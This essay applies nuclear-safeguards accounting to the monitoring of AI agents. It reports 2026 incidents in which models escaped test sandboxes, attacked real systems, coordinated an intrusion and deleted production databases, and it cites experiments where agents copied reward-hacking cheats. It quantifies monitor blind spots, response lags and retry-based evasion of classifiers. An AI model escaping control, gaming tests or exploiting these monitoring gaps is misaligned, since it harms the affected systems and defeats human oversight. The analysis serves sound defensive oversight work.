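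In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and, on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In these evaluations, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open.

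In the most serious case, a model published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It explained in a September review that it had used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts in its first search because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them while collecting material to share with METR, scanned them, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems.

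Detection therefore took roughly seven months. The first search missed the January transcript because the transcript was not in the set it examined, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped. Anthropic found the incident once it searched the right set. It had lacked a complete list of transcripts to check, a problem nuclear inspectors also had when they assumed that a state's initial report covered all its material.

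Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9 per cent) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence. A scan that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would have a 5 per cent chance of finding four out of four. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it began. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so the 472 million transcripts that went no further could include one in which an agent did serious damage inside the company's own network.

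Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, to its internal evaluations. If an agent tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

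Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents. Its new blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents reported in July. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. New after-the-fact monitors that read the agent's reasoning missed the malicious package because they treated the model's mistaken claim that its surroundings were simulated as true, but they caught the others. These results probably overstate the newer monitors' performance, since Anthropic developed them after it knew what had gone wrong.

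The incidents also show why it matters when a review deadline begins. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If a monitor waited for the agent to finish and then passed the case to a reviewer within 30 minutes, a harmful action early in the longest run could go unseen for more than a day. A blocking monitor avoids this delay, but it has to recognise the action using only what has happened so far.

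### Contractor traffic that nobody logged

Anthropic's largest known gap in coverage involved people using its models, not agents acting on their own. From May 2025, the company ran classifiers meant to stop its more capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models.

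The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the August risk report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges over eleven months. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never entered any review process. The classifiers' detection probability for this traffic was therefore zero, regardless of how often they caught dangerous requests elsewhere.

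Anthropic later had one of its models read every message that a person had sent in the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested a model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring about those eleven months but not about the original safety assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was published in February, while the gap was still open. It listed real-time classifiers among the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons and rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but it did not consider the contractor platforms. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low instead of very low, and that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown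 to us" more likely.

A second failure on the same platforms shows how much a measured delay depends on where one starts counting. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026, but the access had begun several weeks earlier.

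### When the legal deadlines begin

Legal duties to report an incident also begin when the company learns of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this point about the European Union's AI Act. Article 73 of the act, which covers high-risk AI systems, allows at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, and less time for the most serious ones. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days.

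California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, works the same way. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority.

These deadlines run from discovery, so they would not have made Anthropic find the January incident any sooner, even if it had been serious enough to fall under either law. A developer that discovers an incident after seven months and reports it two weeks later has met a 15-day deadline. Such a rule can even favour the company with weaker monitoring, because a developer that never looks for incidents has none to report.

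Starting the reporting deadline when a company learns of an incident makes sense, because a company cannot report what it does not know about. But this sets no limit on how long detection can take. The American rules for nuclear companies, by contrast, set separate deadlines for detecting a loss and reporting it.

### What METR could check

Outside reviewers can examine some of what the companies do not publish. For its review in early 2026, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting arguments weak. It recommended wider coverage, and also testing the Claude Code monitoring and other review processes with deliberate attacks. The test results that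 Anthropic published in April came from a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system.

The review of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had no independent view of the monitoring data behind the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review but did not, and it made no redactions to the later one.

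Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not how the company monitors agents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. A similar arrangement could work for monitoring. An evaluator could confirm the coverage and detection figures without publishing exactly which traffic a company samples, which the company may have good reasons not to reveal.

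METR has also agreed to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic has promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and has given employees permission to share confidential information. This should let METR look for cases the company's own searches missed. Preparing for the investigation has already uncovered one such case.

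## Calculating a target for a monitor of AI agents

A company needs a target to judge figures like these, and it can derive one using the nuclear inspectors' method. In an invented example, a company's AI agents maintain its software and databases. The agents take a million actions a day, each action leaves a record, and a monitor reads every record soon afterwards. A large AI developer could plausibly reach that scale. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its coding agents in five months, and one trajectory can contain many actions.

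The company most wants to prevent an agent from sending its whole customer database to an outside server. Its systems let an agent transfer at most 5 per cent of the database at a time, and each transfer takes two minutes. The theft therefore takes at least 20 transfers and 40 minutes.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Theft of the whole database | Chosen |
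| Harmful actions needed (k) | 20 | Follows from the transfer limit, which the company chose |
| Time the fastest campaign takes | 40 minutes | Measured |
| Probability of detecting a campaign | 90% | Chosen |
| Response lag | 30 minutes | Measured in drills |
| Share of actions the monitor sees | 100% | Measured |
| Attempts per year | 1 | Guessed |
| Records per day | 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Human reviews per day | 1,000 | Chosen, by setting a budget |
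| Confidence required from testing | 95% | Chosen |

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the monitor's misses are independent.

### The catch rate per action

The company could arrive at 90 per cent by deciding that it can tolerate one theft every ten years and guessing that its agents will attempt one a year. If the monitor catches each harmful action with probability p, a campaign of k actions escapes with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to the tolerable miss probability β gives

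p = 1 − β^(1/k)

This is the inspectors' sampling formula, with the catch rate in place of the share of containers they test.

| Actions in the campaign | Catch rate for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 37% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 11% | 14% | 21% |

The number of actions affects the required detection rate per action more here than the campaign target does. For a campaign of 20 actions, raising the target from 90 to 99 per cent roughly doubles the required rate, from 11 to 21 per cent. If one action could do all the damage, the rate would have to be 90 per cent even for the lower target.

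The company can change k, whereas inspectors cannot change how much plutonium a bomb requires. If the company halves the transfer limit to 2.5 per cent of the database, the theft takes 40 transfers, and a monitor that catches 6 per cent of them meets the target. The company also has to be honest about how much loss it could bear. If losing a quarter of the database would be nearly as bad as losing all of it, k is 5 under the original 5 per cent limit.

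For some harms, k is 1 whatever the company does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to check an agent's riskier actions before they run, blocked the commands.

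Actions in real incidents can be hard to count. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in a cybersecurity test had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about two per affected run, but most were part of one agent's sustained effort to plant malicious code in a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and pressed a maintainer to accept the code. An analyst could count this effort as one attack or as a long series of steps. When the count is uncertain, a company should plan for the lower number, because it leads to a stricter target.

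### Subtracting the response lag

An 11 per cent catch rate would be enough only if someone could stop the agent at the moment of detection. Suppose the monitor takes 5 minutes to read a record and raise an alarm, the alarm waits 10 minutes for a reviewer, the reviewer needs 10 minutes to understand it, and cutting off the agent takes another 5. The lag is then 30 minutes.

The fifth transfer begins at minute 8. If the monitor flags it, the agent stops at minute 38, just as the last transfer begins. If the monitor first flags the sixth transfer, the agent stops at minute 40, when the whole database has gone. Fifteen of the 20 transfers therefore come too late for an alarm to prevent the theft, and the monitor has only five useful chances. If m actions fall within the lag, the formula becomes

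p = 1 − β^(1/(k − m))

and the required catch rate rises from 11 to 37 per cent.

| Response lag | Transfers that count | Catch rate for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 14% |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 21% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 37% |
| 36 minutes | 2 | 68% |
| 38 minutes | 1 | 90% |
| 40 minutes or more | 0 | No rate is high enough |

The first ten minutes of lag barely change the required rate, but it more than doubles as the lag grows from 30 to 38 minutes. Under the IAEA's rule, which sets the detection time at one to three times the conversion time, this company's detection time would be between 40 minutes and two hours, and even 40 minutes would be too long.

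Few organisations have shown that they can respond within 30 minutes. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the agents' harmful actions had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring, rather than anything built to monitor the test, raised the alert after detecting data leaving through an anonymity network. An hour is quick by the standards of most incident reports, but it would still be 20 minutes too slow to save any of the database.

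The company could respond by slowing the agents down. If its systems allowed only one transfer every ten minutes, the theft would take more than three hours. With a lag of an hour, the first 14 transfers would count and the required catch rate would be about 15 per cent. The limit would also delay legitimate transfers, so this works best for actions that agents rarely need to take quickly.

The lag matters less when the theft is slow. If an agent took one part of the database each day for 20 days, 19 transfers would count, and a catch rate of 11 per cent would again be about enough. To examine the transfers together, the company would have to keep its records for at least 20 days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on that report, says that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it had caught several attacks on its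 customers only by looking across many requests.

### Holding actions for approval

If the whole campaign fits within the lag, the company has to hold each transfer until someone or something approves it. Every transfer then counts, including the last, and the required rate returns to 11 per cent. But an approver can also miss a harmful action.

Human approvers may miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. In ordinary use, however, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

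By the company's formula, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent is just enough to protect the database, since a person who catches each transfer at that rate has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20. But the testers became less attentive, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At 5 per cent, the chance of catching a 20-transfer theft falls to 64 per cent. For a harm that takes only one action, even auto mode's 89 per cent falls just short of the target.

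### What counts as a catch

The required rate of 37 per cent applies to the whole process, including filters and reviewers. If the invented company's filter kept four of five true alarms, as one of Anthropic's did in a small test, and its reviewers escalated nine in ten of those, the monitor itself would have to flag about 51 per cent of harmful transfers.

Incomplete coverage reduces the rate much further. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2 per cent. If the company in the example sampled 0.2 per cent of its records and judged each one separately, even a perfect monitor would reach 90 per cent detection only for campaigns of at least about 1,150 actions.

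A complete gap in coverage also makes incidents hard to investigate. The same commentary describes an unmonitored agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, but without a monitoring record they could not confirm what the agent had been trying to do.

### What happens after the first detection

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of campaigns meets the target if there is one attempt. If there are ten, and the company deals with each detected attempt separately and keeps its agents running, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and on average one attempt succeeds.

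If the company instead ends the deployment at the first detection, the probability of at least one theft is only 10 per cent, because a theft can occur only if the monitor misses the first attempt. The average number of thefts falls from 1 to about 0.11, although the monitor's catch rate is unchanged.

This also makes the target much less dependent on the number of attempts. If the deployment ends at the first detection, the company faces the same 10 per cent risk whether the agents would have made one attempt or a hundred. The number of attempts is the least reliable input in the table. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its 43 runs. When Anthropic (2026) later recreated part of a similar incident in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Both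 tests were artificial and made harmful behaviour more likely, so they are a poor basis for predicting how often an agent would try to steal a database in ordinary work.

The rule works only if the attempts come one after another. If ten agents running the same model began stealing data within the same half hour, all ten could finish before anyone responded to the first alarm, and the risk would be 65 per cent again. "Ending the deployment" also has to mean stopping every agent that might behave the same way, not just the one that was caught.

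Organisations have responded this broadly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the three incidents the next day. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Both were pausing tests, whereas a company whose agents run its business would lose more by pausing them and would be more tempted to wait until it was certain.

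A company might not want to stop an agent at the first alarm, because the agent may look for a safer way to continue. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. The session returns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions from real sessions. If the misses were independent, an agent that kept attempting dangerous actions would have a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one past the classifier before the limit of three stopped it. If only the limit of 20 applied, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

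But the classifier also blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. In a session with 200 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55 per cent, so ending every session at the first block would make long tasks nearly impossible. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block.

The invented company could allow retries after an automatic block but stop all its agents once a reviewer confirms an attempted theft, and keep them stopped until it finds the cause. American nuclear companies generally must do the same with a process after an alarm for a large loss. The 10 per cent figure depends on reviewers confirming true alarms, so the calculation has to include the time they take and the alarms they wrongly dismiss.

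### The false alarm budget

Nearly all the company's million daily records are harmless. If its staff can review 1,000 alarms a day, no more than 0.1 per cent of harmless records can lead to a human review. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which the IAEA uses for its statistical tests, would produce 50,000 alarms a day.

At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 167 hours, or a day's work for about 28 people reading six hours each. Reviewing 50,000 alarms a day would take about 1,400 people. If the company kept its 28 reviewers, it would end the first day with 49,000 unread alarms, enough to occupy them for seven weeks. A real theft among those alarms might go unread for weeks, and the 30-minute lag would not hold. A high false alarm rate can therefore delay detection as well as raise its cost.

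The false alarm limit applies only to flags that reach a person, so the monitor can flag more records if a second-stage filter removes most of the false alarms. At Anthropic's April 2026 rates, if the monitor flagged 1 per cent of records and the filter discarded 95 per cent of those flags, about 500 records a day would reach the company's reviewers, half of what they can handle.

Auto mode's two-stage classifier shows how many attacks such a filter can miss. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags.

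| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Constructed data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 21 but roughly triples the misses. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a million harmless actions a day would still produce 4,000 false alarms, four times the company's limit. Auto mode can tolerate that rate because the agent usually responds to a block by trying something else, and no reviewer has to read the alarm.

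A company can tolerate still more false alarms when the response is automatic and takes few resources. *Real-Time Failure Detection for Coding Agents* (2026) describes Dubey's research on monitors that take about 200 microseconds per step and detect 71 per cent of agent failures, such as endless repetition of the same command, at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Rolling back the flagged work recovered 45 per cent of it. These monitors look for ordinary failures rather than theft, so their 71 per cent detection rate does not show that they would meet the company's 37 per cent target. Reducing their false alarm rate from 5 per cent to the company's limit of 0.1 per cent would also make them miss more real problems. The company should therefore require a single monitor to meet both the 37 per cent target and the 0.1 per cent limit at the same setting.

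### How many test attacks are enough

False alarms are easy to measure because harmless records are plentiful. Anthropic, for example, tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions. Misses are harder to measure because someone has to construct attacks or wait for real ones.

Suppose the monitor catches all of n independent test attacks. If its true miss rate were β, it would do this with probability (1 − β)^n. For 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below β, the company needs enough attacks to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

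n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − β)

| Miss rate the company wants to rule out | Attacks needed with no misses | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Each tenfold improvement in the claim takes about ten times as many attacks. The company has to fix the number of attacks in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results happened to look good. It also has to restart the test if it changes the monitor or its filters.

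The company can test single transfers or whole campaigns. Testing single transfers is easier, because catching 25 of 50 is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor catches more than 37 per cent of them. But that rate implies catching 90 per cent of campaigns only if the misses are independent. Running 29 complete thefts, with reviewers who don't know which alarms are tests, would avoid that assumption. The company could also measure the response lag by counting the transfers each agent had completed when someone stopped it.

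The 29 thefts also have to be different enough from one another to count separately. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But there were only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be about 4 per cent.

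The results of those tests also depended on the agent's own resistance to attack. Without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so a series of 720 attempts would produce no successes about half the time even with no monitor. To test the monitor itself, a tester needs agents that carry out the harmful action.

The developer should not see all the attacks beforehand either. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and withheld another. After Anthropic improved auto mode, auto mode caught about half the attacks in the withheld set that it had previously missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. That would be within the company's 10 per cent limit for a harm that takes one action, if the company's agents attacked in similar ways.

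Real cases are more convincing than constructed ones, but scarce. The 17 per cent miss rate for auto mode comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 10 to about 30 per cent. Auto mode missed only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 constructed thefts, but Anthropic calls 17 per cent "the honest number". If the invented company saw a similar gap between real and constructed cases, it would do better to base its target on the real ones, despite the uncertainty.

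### Different targets for different actions

Applying the database target to everything the agents do would waste most of the reviewers' time. Partnership on AI would match controls to an action's stakes and reversibility, and to the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. It gives examples of all three but no numbers, so the numbers in the table are invented.

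| Type of harm | Example | Campaign detection | Actions that count | Catch rate per action | Test campaigns with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to undo | Damage to a test system | 50% | 5 | 13% | 5 |
| High stakes, many steps | Theft of the customer database | 90% | 5 | 37% | 29 |
| High stakes, one irreversible step | Deletion of the database and its backups | 99% | 1 | 99%, before the action | 299 |

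Somebody has to decide which harms belong in which row. The severity scale from Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions could help, although its scores also depend on judgement. It runs from 0 for a reversible action in the user's own workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Deleting records from a live database scored 7.

Auto mode already sorts actions in a similar way. Without a check, agents can read files and edit those inside a project, where version history makes changes easy to review and undo. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands and work outside the project.

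Grading also changes the false alarm limits. Suppose 900,000 of the company's daily actions could do only minor damage, 99,000 could contribute to a data theft, and 1,000 could delete something permanently. If the company assigns 100, 600 and 300 daily reviews to these groups, a person can review about 0.01 per cent of the minor actions, 0.6 per cent of those that could contribute to a theft, and 30 per cent of the possible deletions. A monitor with a 30 per cent false alarm rate would be useless across the whole company but could work well on those 1,000 actions.

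Wide affordances make it harder to assign an action to the right group, because an agent that chooses and combines its own tools may find a way to harm the database in fewer steps than the company assumed. If the agent is restricted to a fixed set of tools, the company can list every way it could harm the database. The company could restrict the agent's tools or plan for a smaller k.

The 99 per cent target for deletions is hard to meet, since auto mode blocked only 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. That advice makes more sense if such reviews are rare and concern something substantial. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. If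 neither people nor classifiers can reach the target, the company can keep a backup that no agent has permission to delete. Losing the main database would then be a costly interruption, and a lower detection target would be enough.

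## Where the comparison with nuclear safeguards fails

The invented company could calculate a target because stealing its database took 20 transfers and 40 minutes, and because it assumed the monitor's misses were independent. For many of the harms an agent could do, a target would be harder to calculate. Nuclear safeguards also depend partly on the threat of punishment, and it is not obvious what would count as punishment for an AI agent.

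### Theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear material accounting can reveal a removal because taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant leaves the plant 8 kilograms short. This method doesn't work for data or passwords, which an agent can copy while leaving the original intact. If an agent copied a customer database, a count of the records before and after would show no loss. Accounting could still work for money and computing time, since money that reaches one account has left another, and a chip that is busy with one job has less time for the rest. A company could compare the computing time its machines used with the time its approved jobs needed, and a persistent gap might mean that an agent was using the machines for its own purposes.

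A significant quantity is also a threshold, since a state cannot make a bomb from a few grams of plutonium. An AI agent, however, may cause serious harm with a single mistake. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS lost a significant amount of data.

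A company can still create a threshold by limiting what each action can do, as the invented company did with its transfers. If PocketOS had kept one backup beyond the agent's reach, the same mistake would have done much less damage. But this works only for harm that can be divided into smaller amounts, which rules out harms such as exposing a password.

Another approach, proposed by the blogger fissionstack in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, is to account for the agents instead of the harm. A company would track each agent's identity across sessions, its current capabilities (such as memory, tools and permission to copy itself), and its lineage, meaning which agents it came from. The inventory would record when an agent is created, forks into two, merges with another or is retired. Any other change would count as an anomaly unless declared.

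The simplest balance would cover only the number of agents:

expected agents = opening count + creations + forks − mergers − retirements

A company that starts the week with 1,000 agents and records 200 creations, 300 forks, 50 mergers and 400 retirements should have 1,050. If its servers are running 1,053, three agents are unaccounted for. A small gap at a plutonium plant usually means measurement error, but software can count agents exactly, so even one extra agent is worth investigating.

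The count is exact only if the company has defined what one agent is. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a householder who asks an agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and calls on agents from other companies. By the time the FBI asks who broke into a neighbour's network, some of these agents no longer exist. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, but that the computing infrastructure can give each instance a short-lived credential to distinguish it from the others. Counting is therefore feasible inside one company, but much harder when agents from several companies work together.

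A balanced inventory would not show that the agents had behaved well. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) proposes checking whether each change to an agent's stored records was properly authorized, but acknowledges that passing these checks does not guarantee that the agent follows its stored norms. The PocketOS agent was a known agent working on an assigned task, so a perfect inventory would have contained nothing unusual. Like Iraq's undeclared sites, an agent running on machines outside the inventory would not appear in the balance.

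Accounting for agents can improve coverage. Fissionstack borrows another nuclear idea, continuity of knowledge, which inspectors lose when a seal breaks or a camera fails. For an AI system, a continuity score would decay whenever logging stopped and recover after an independent check. If the score fell too low, the system would automatically lose some of its permissions. Such a rule might have exposed the setting that left contractors' traffic at Anthropic unlogged for eleven months.

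### Harm that takes seconds

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A state with stolen plutonium metal needs at least a week to turn it into bomb parts, and other governments can in principle use that week to respond. When an agent deletes a database, the harm is immediate. Brundage makes a similar point in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* about "breakout time", the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. Brundage thinks nobody knows yet how long the equivalent would be for AI. A dangerous change might take hours, minutes or even seconds, or the most dangerous activities might take months.

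Agents have already caused harm that took days to unfold. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model used a software repository as a message board, reached the open internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, exchanging more than 70,000 messages in five days. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, which would have been early enough to make a difference.

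OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is short compared with an attack that takes five days, but it is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

Automatic responses can be much faster. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second on average. At a steady rate, a rule that halted the agent after 100 deletions would have stopped it within a quarter of a second and saved nearly all the files. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after agents in its own tests targeted real people, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring its evaluations as they ran.

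Neither measure helps if one command does all the damage. A target for detection time is then useless, because any check after the command is too late. The company instead has to set a detection probability for a check before the action, and decide how much delay to harmless work it will accept. Daley (2026) raises the same concern in *Proving the Negative* about a treaty to limit AI training, writing that inspectors get "information, not a warning" if they detect a banned training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

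### Misses that come together

The most serious mathematical weakness is the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose a monitor never recognises 5 per cent of attack types, and has a 90 per cent chance of catching each harmful action in an attack of any other type. On average it misses 14.5 per cent of harmful actions. A company that knew only this average would calculate that a campaign of 20 actions escapes with probability

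0.145²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

The true probability is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1²⁰ ≈ 0.05

| Actions in the campaign | Miss rate if misses were independent | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0.000000000000002% | 5.0% |

The formula is right for one action but wrong by about 15 orders of magnitude for 20 actions. In the invented company, dividing a theft into more steps greatly reduced the catch rate that the monitor needed. Here, steps beyond the second or third add almost no benefit, and the monitor cannot meet a campaign target of 99 per cent however many steps the agent takes. An agent that happened to prefer one of the unrecognised types would escape every time.

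A company can look for this problem by testing whole campaigns of many different types. Repeating a familiar attack would not reveal it, even after a thousand attempts. If the monitor cannot detect 5 per cent of types, the company must test 59 randomly chosen types for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the monitor cannot detect.

The company could also add a second monitor. If it also fails to recognise 5 per cent of types, but for unrelated reasons, only 0.25 per cent of types escape both monitors. If both miss the same types, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because a camera and a laboratory measurement rarely fail for the same reason, whereas two AI models may have learned from much the same data.

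Agents' attempts can cluster as well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they could not complete. In many experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The results below are for the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

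| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Catching a violation does not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would limit the spread.

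Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

These results are strong evidence that one agent's misconduct can make another's more likely, at least for some models, but every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem in the network experiments, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

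The experiments measured how often agents cheat. They did not measure how often monitors miss the cheating, which copying also affects. Suppose ten agents each attempt a long campaign under the monitor with the 5 per cent blind spot. If they use ten unrelated types of attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent, and the chance that all ten succeed is negligible. If they all copy the same attack, the monitor catches either all of them or none, and the chance that all ten succeed is 5 per cent. The average number of successful campaigns is 0.5 in both cases, but copying makes a loss less likely and, when one occurs, much larger.

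Something similar happened in the attack on Hugging Face, where METR (2026) found that agents typically came across the message board and then joined the attack. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, and that safety properties established for one agent often fail to hold for a group. But 700 agents that exchange 70,000 messages leave far more evidence than one agent working alone, so a company that reads the messages may find a coordinated attack easier to catch.

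### What a penalty could mean to an agent

The deterrence condition from the inspection games assumes that a violator cares about the penalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would affect them. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared the incidents of 2026 with theories of human crime and found nothing in the incidents that corresponded to classical deterrence.

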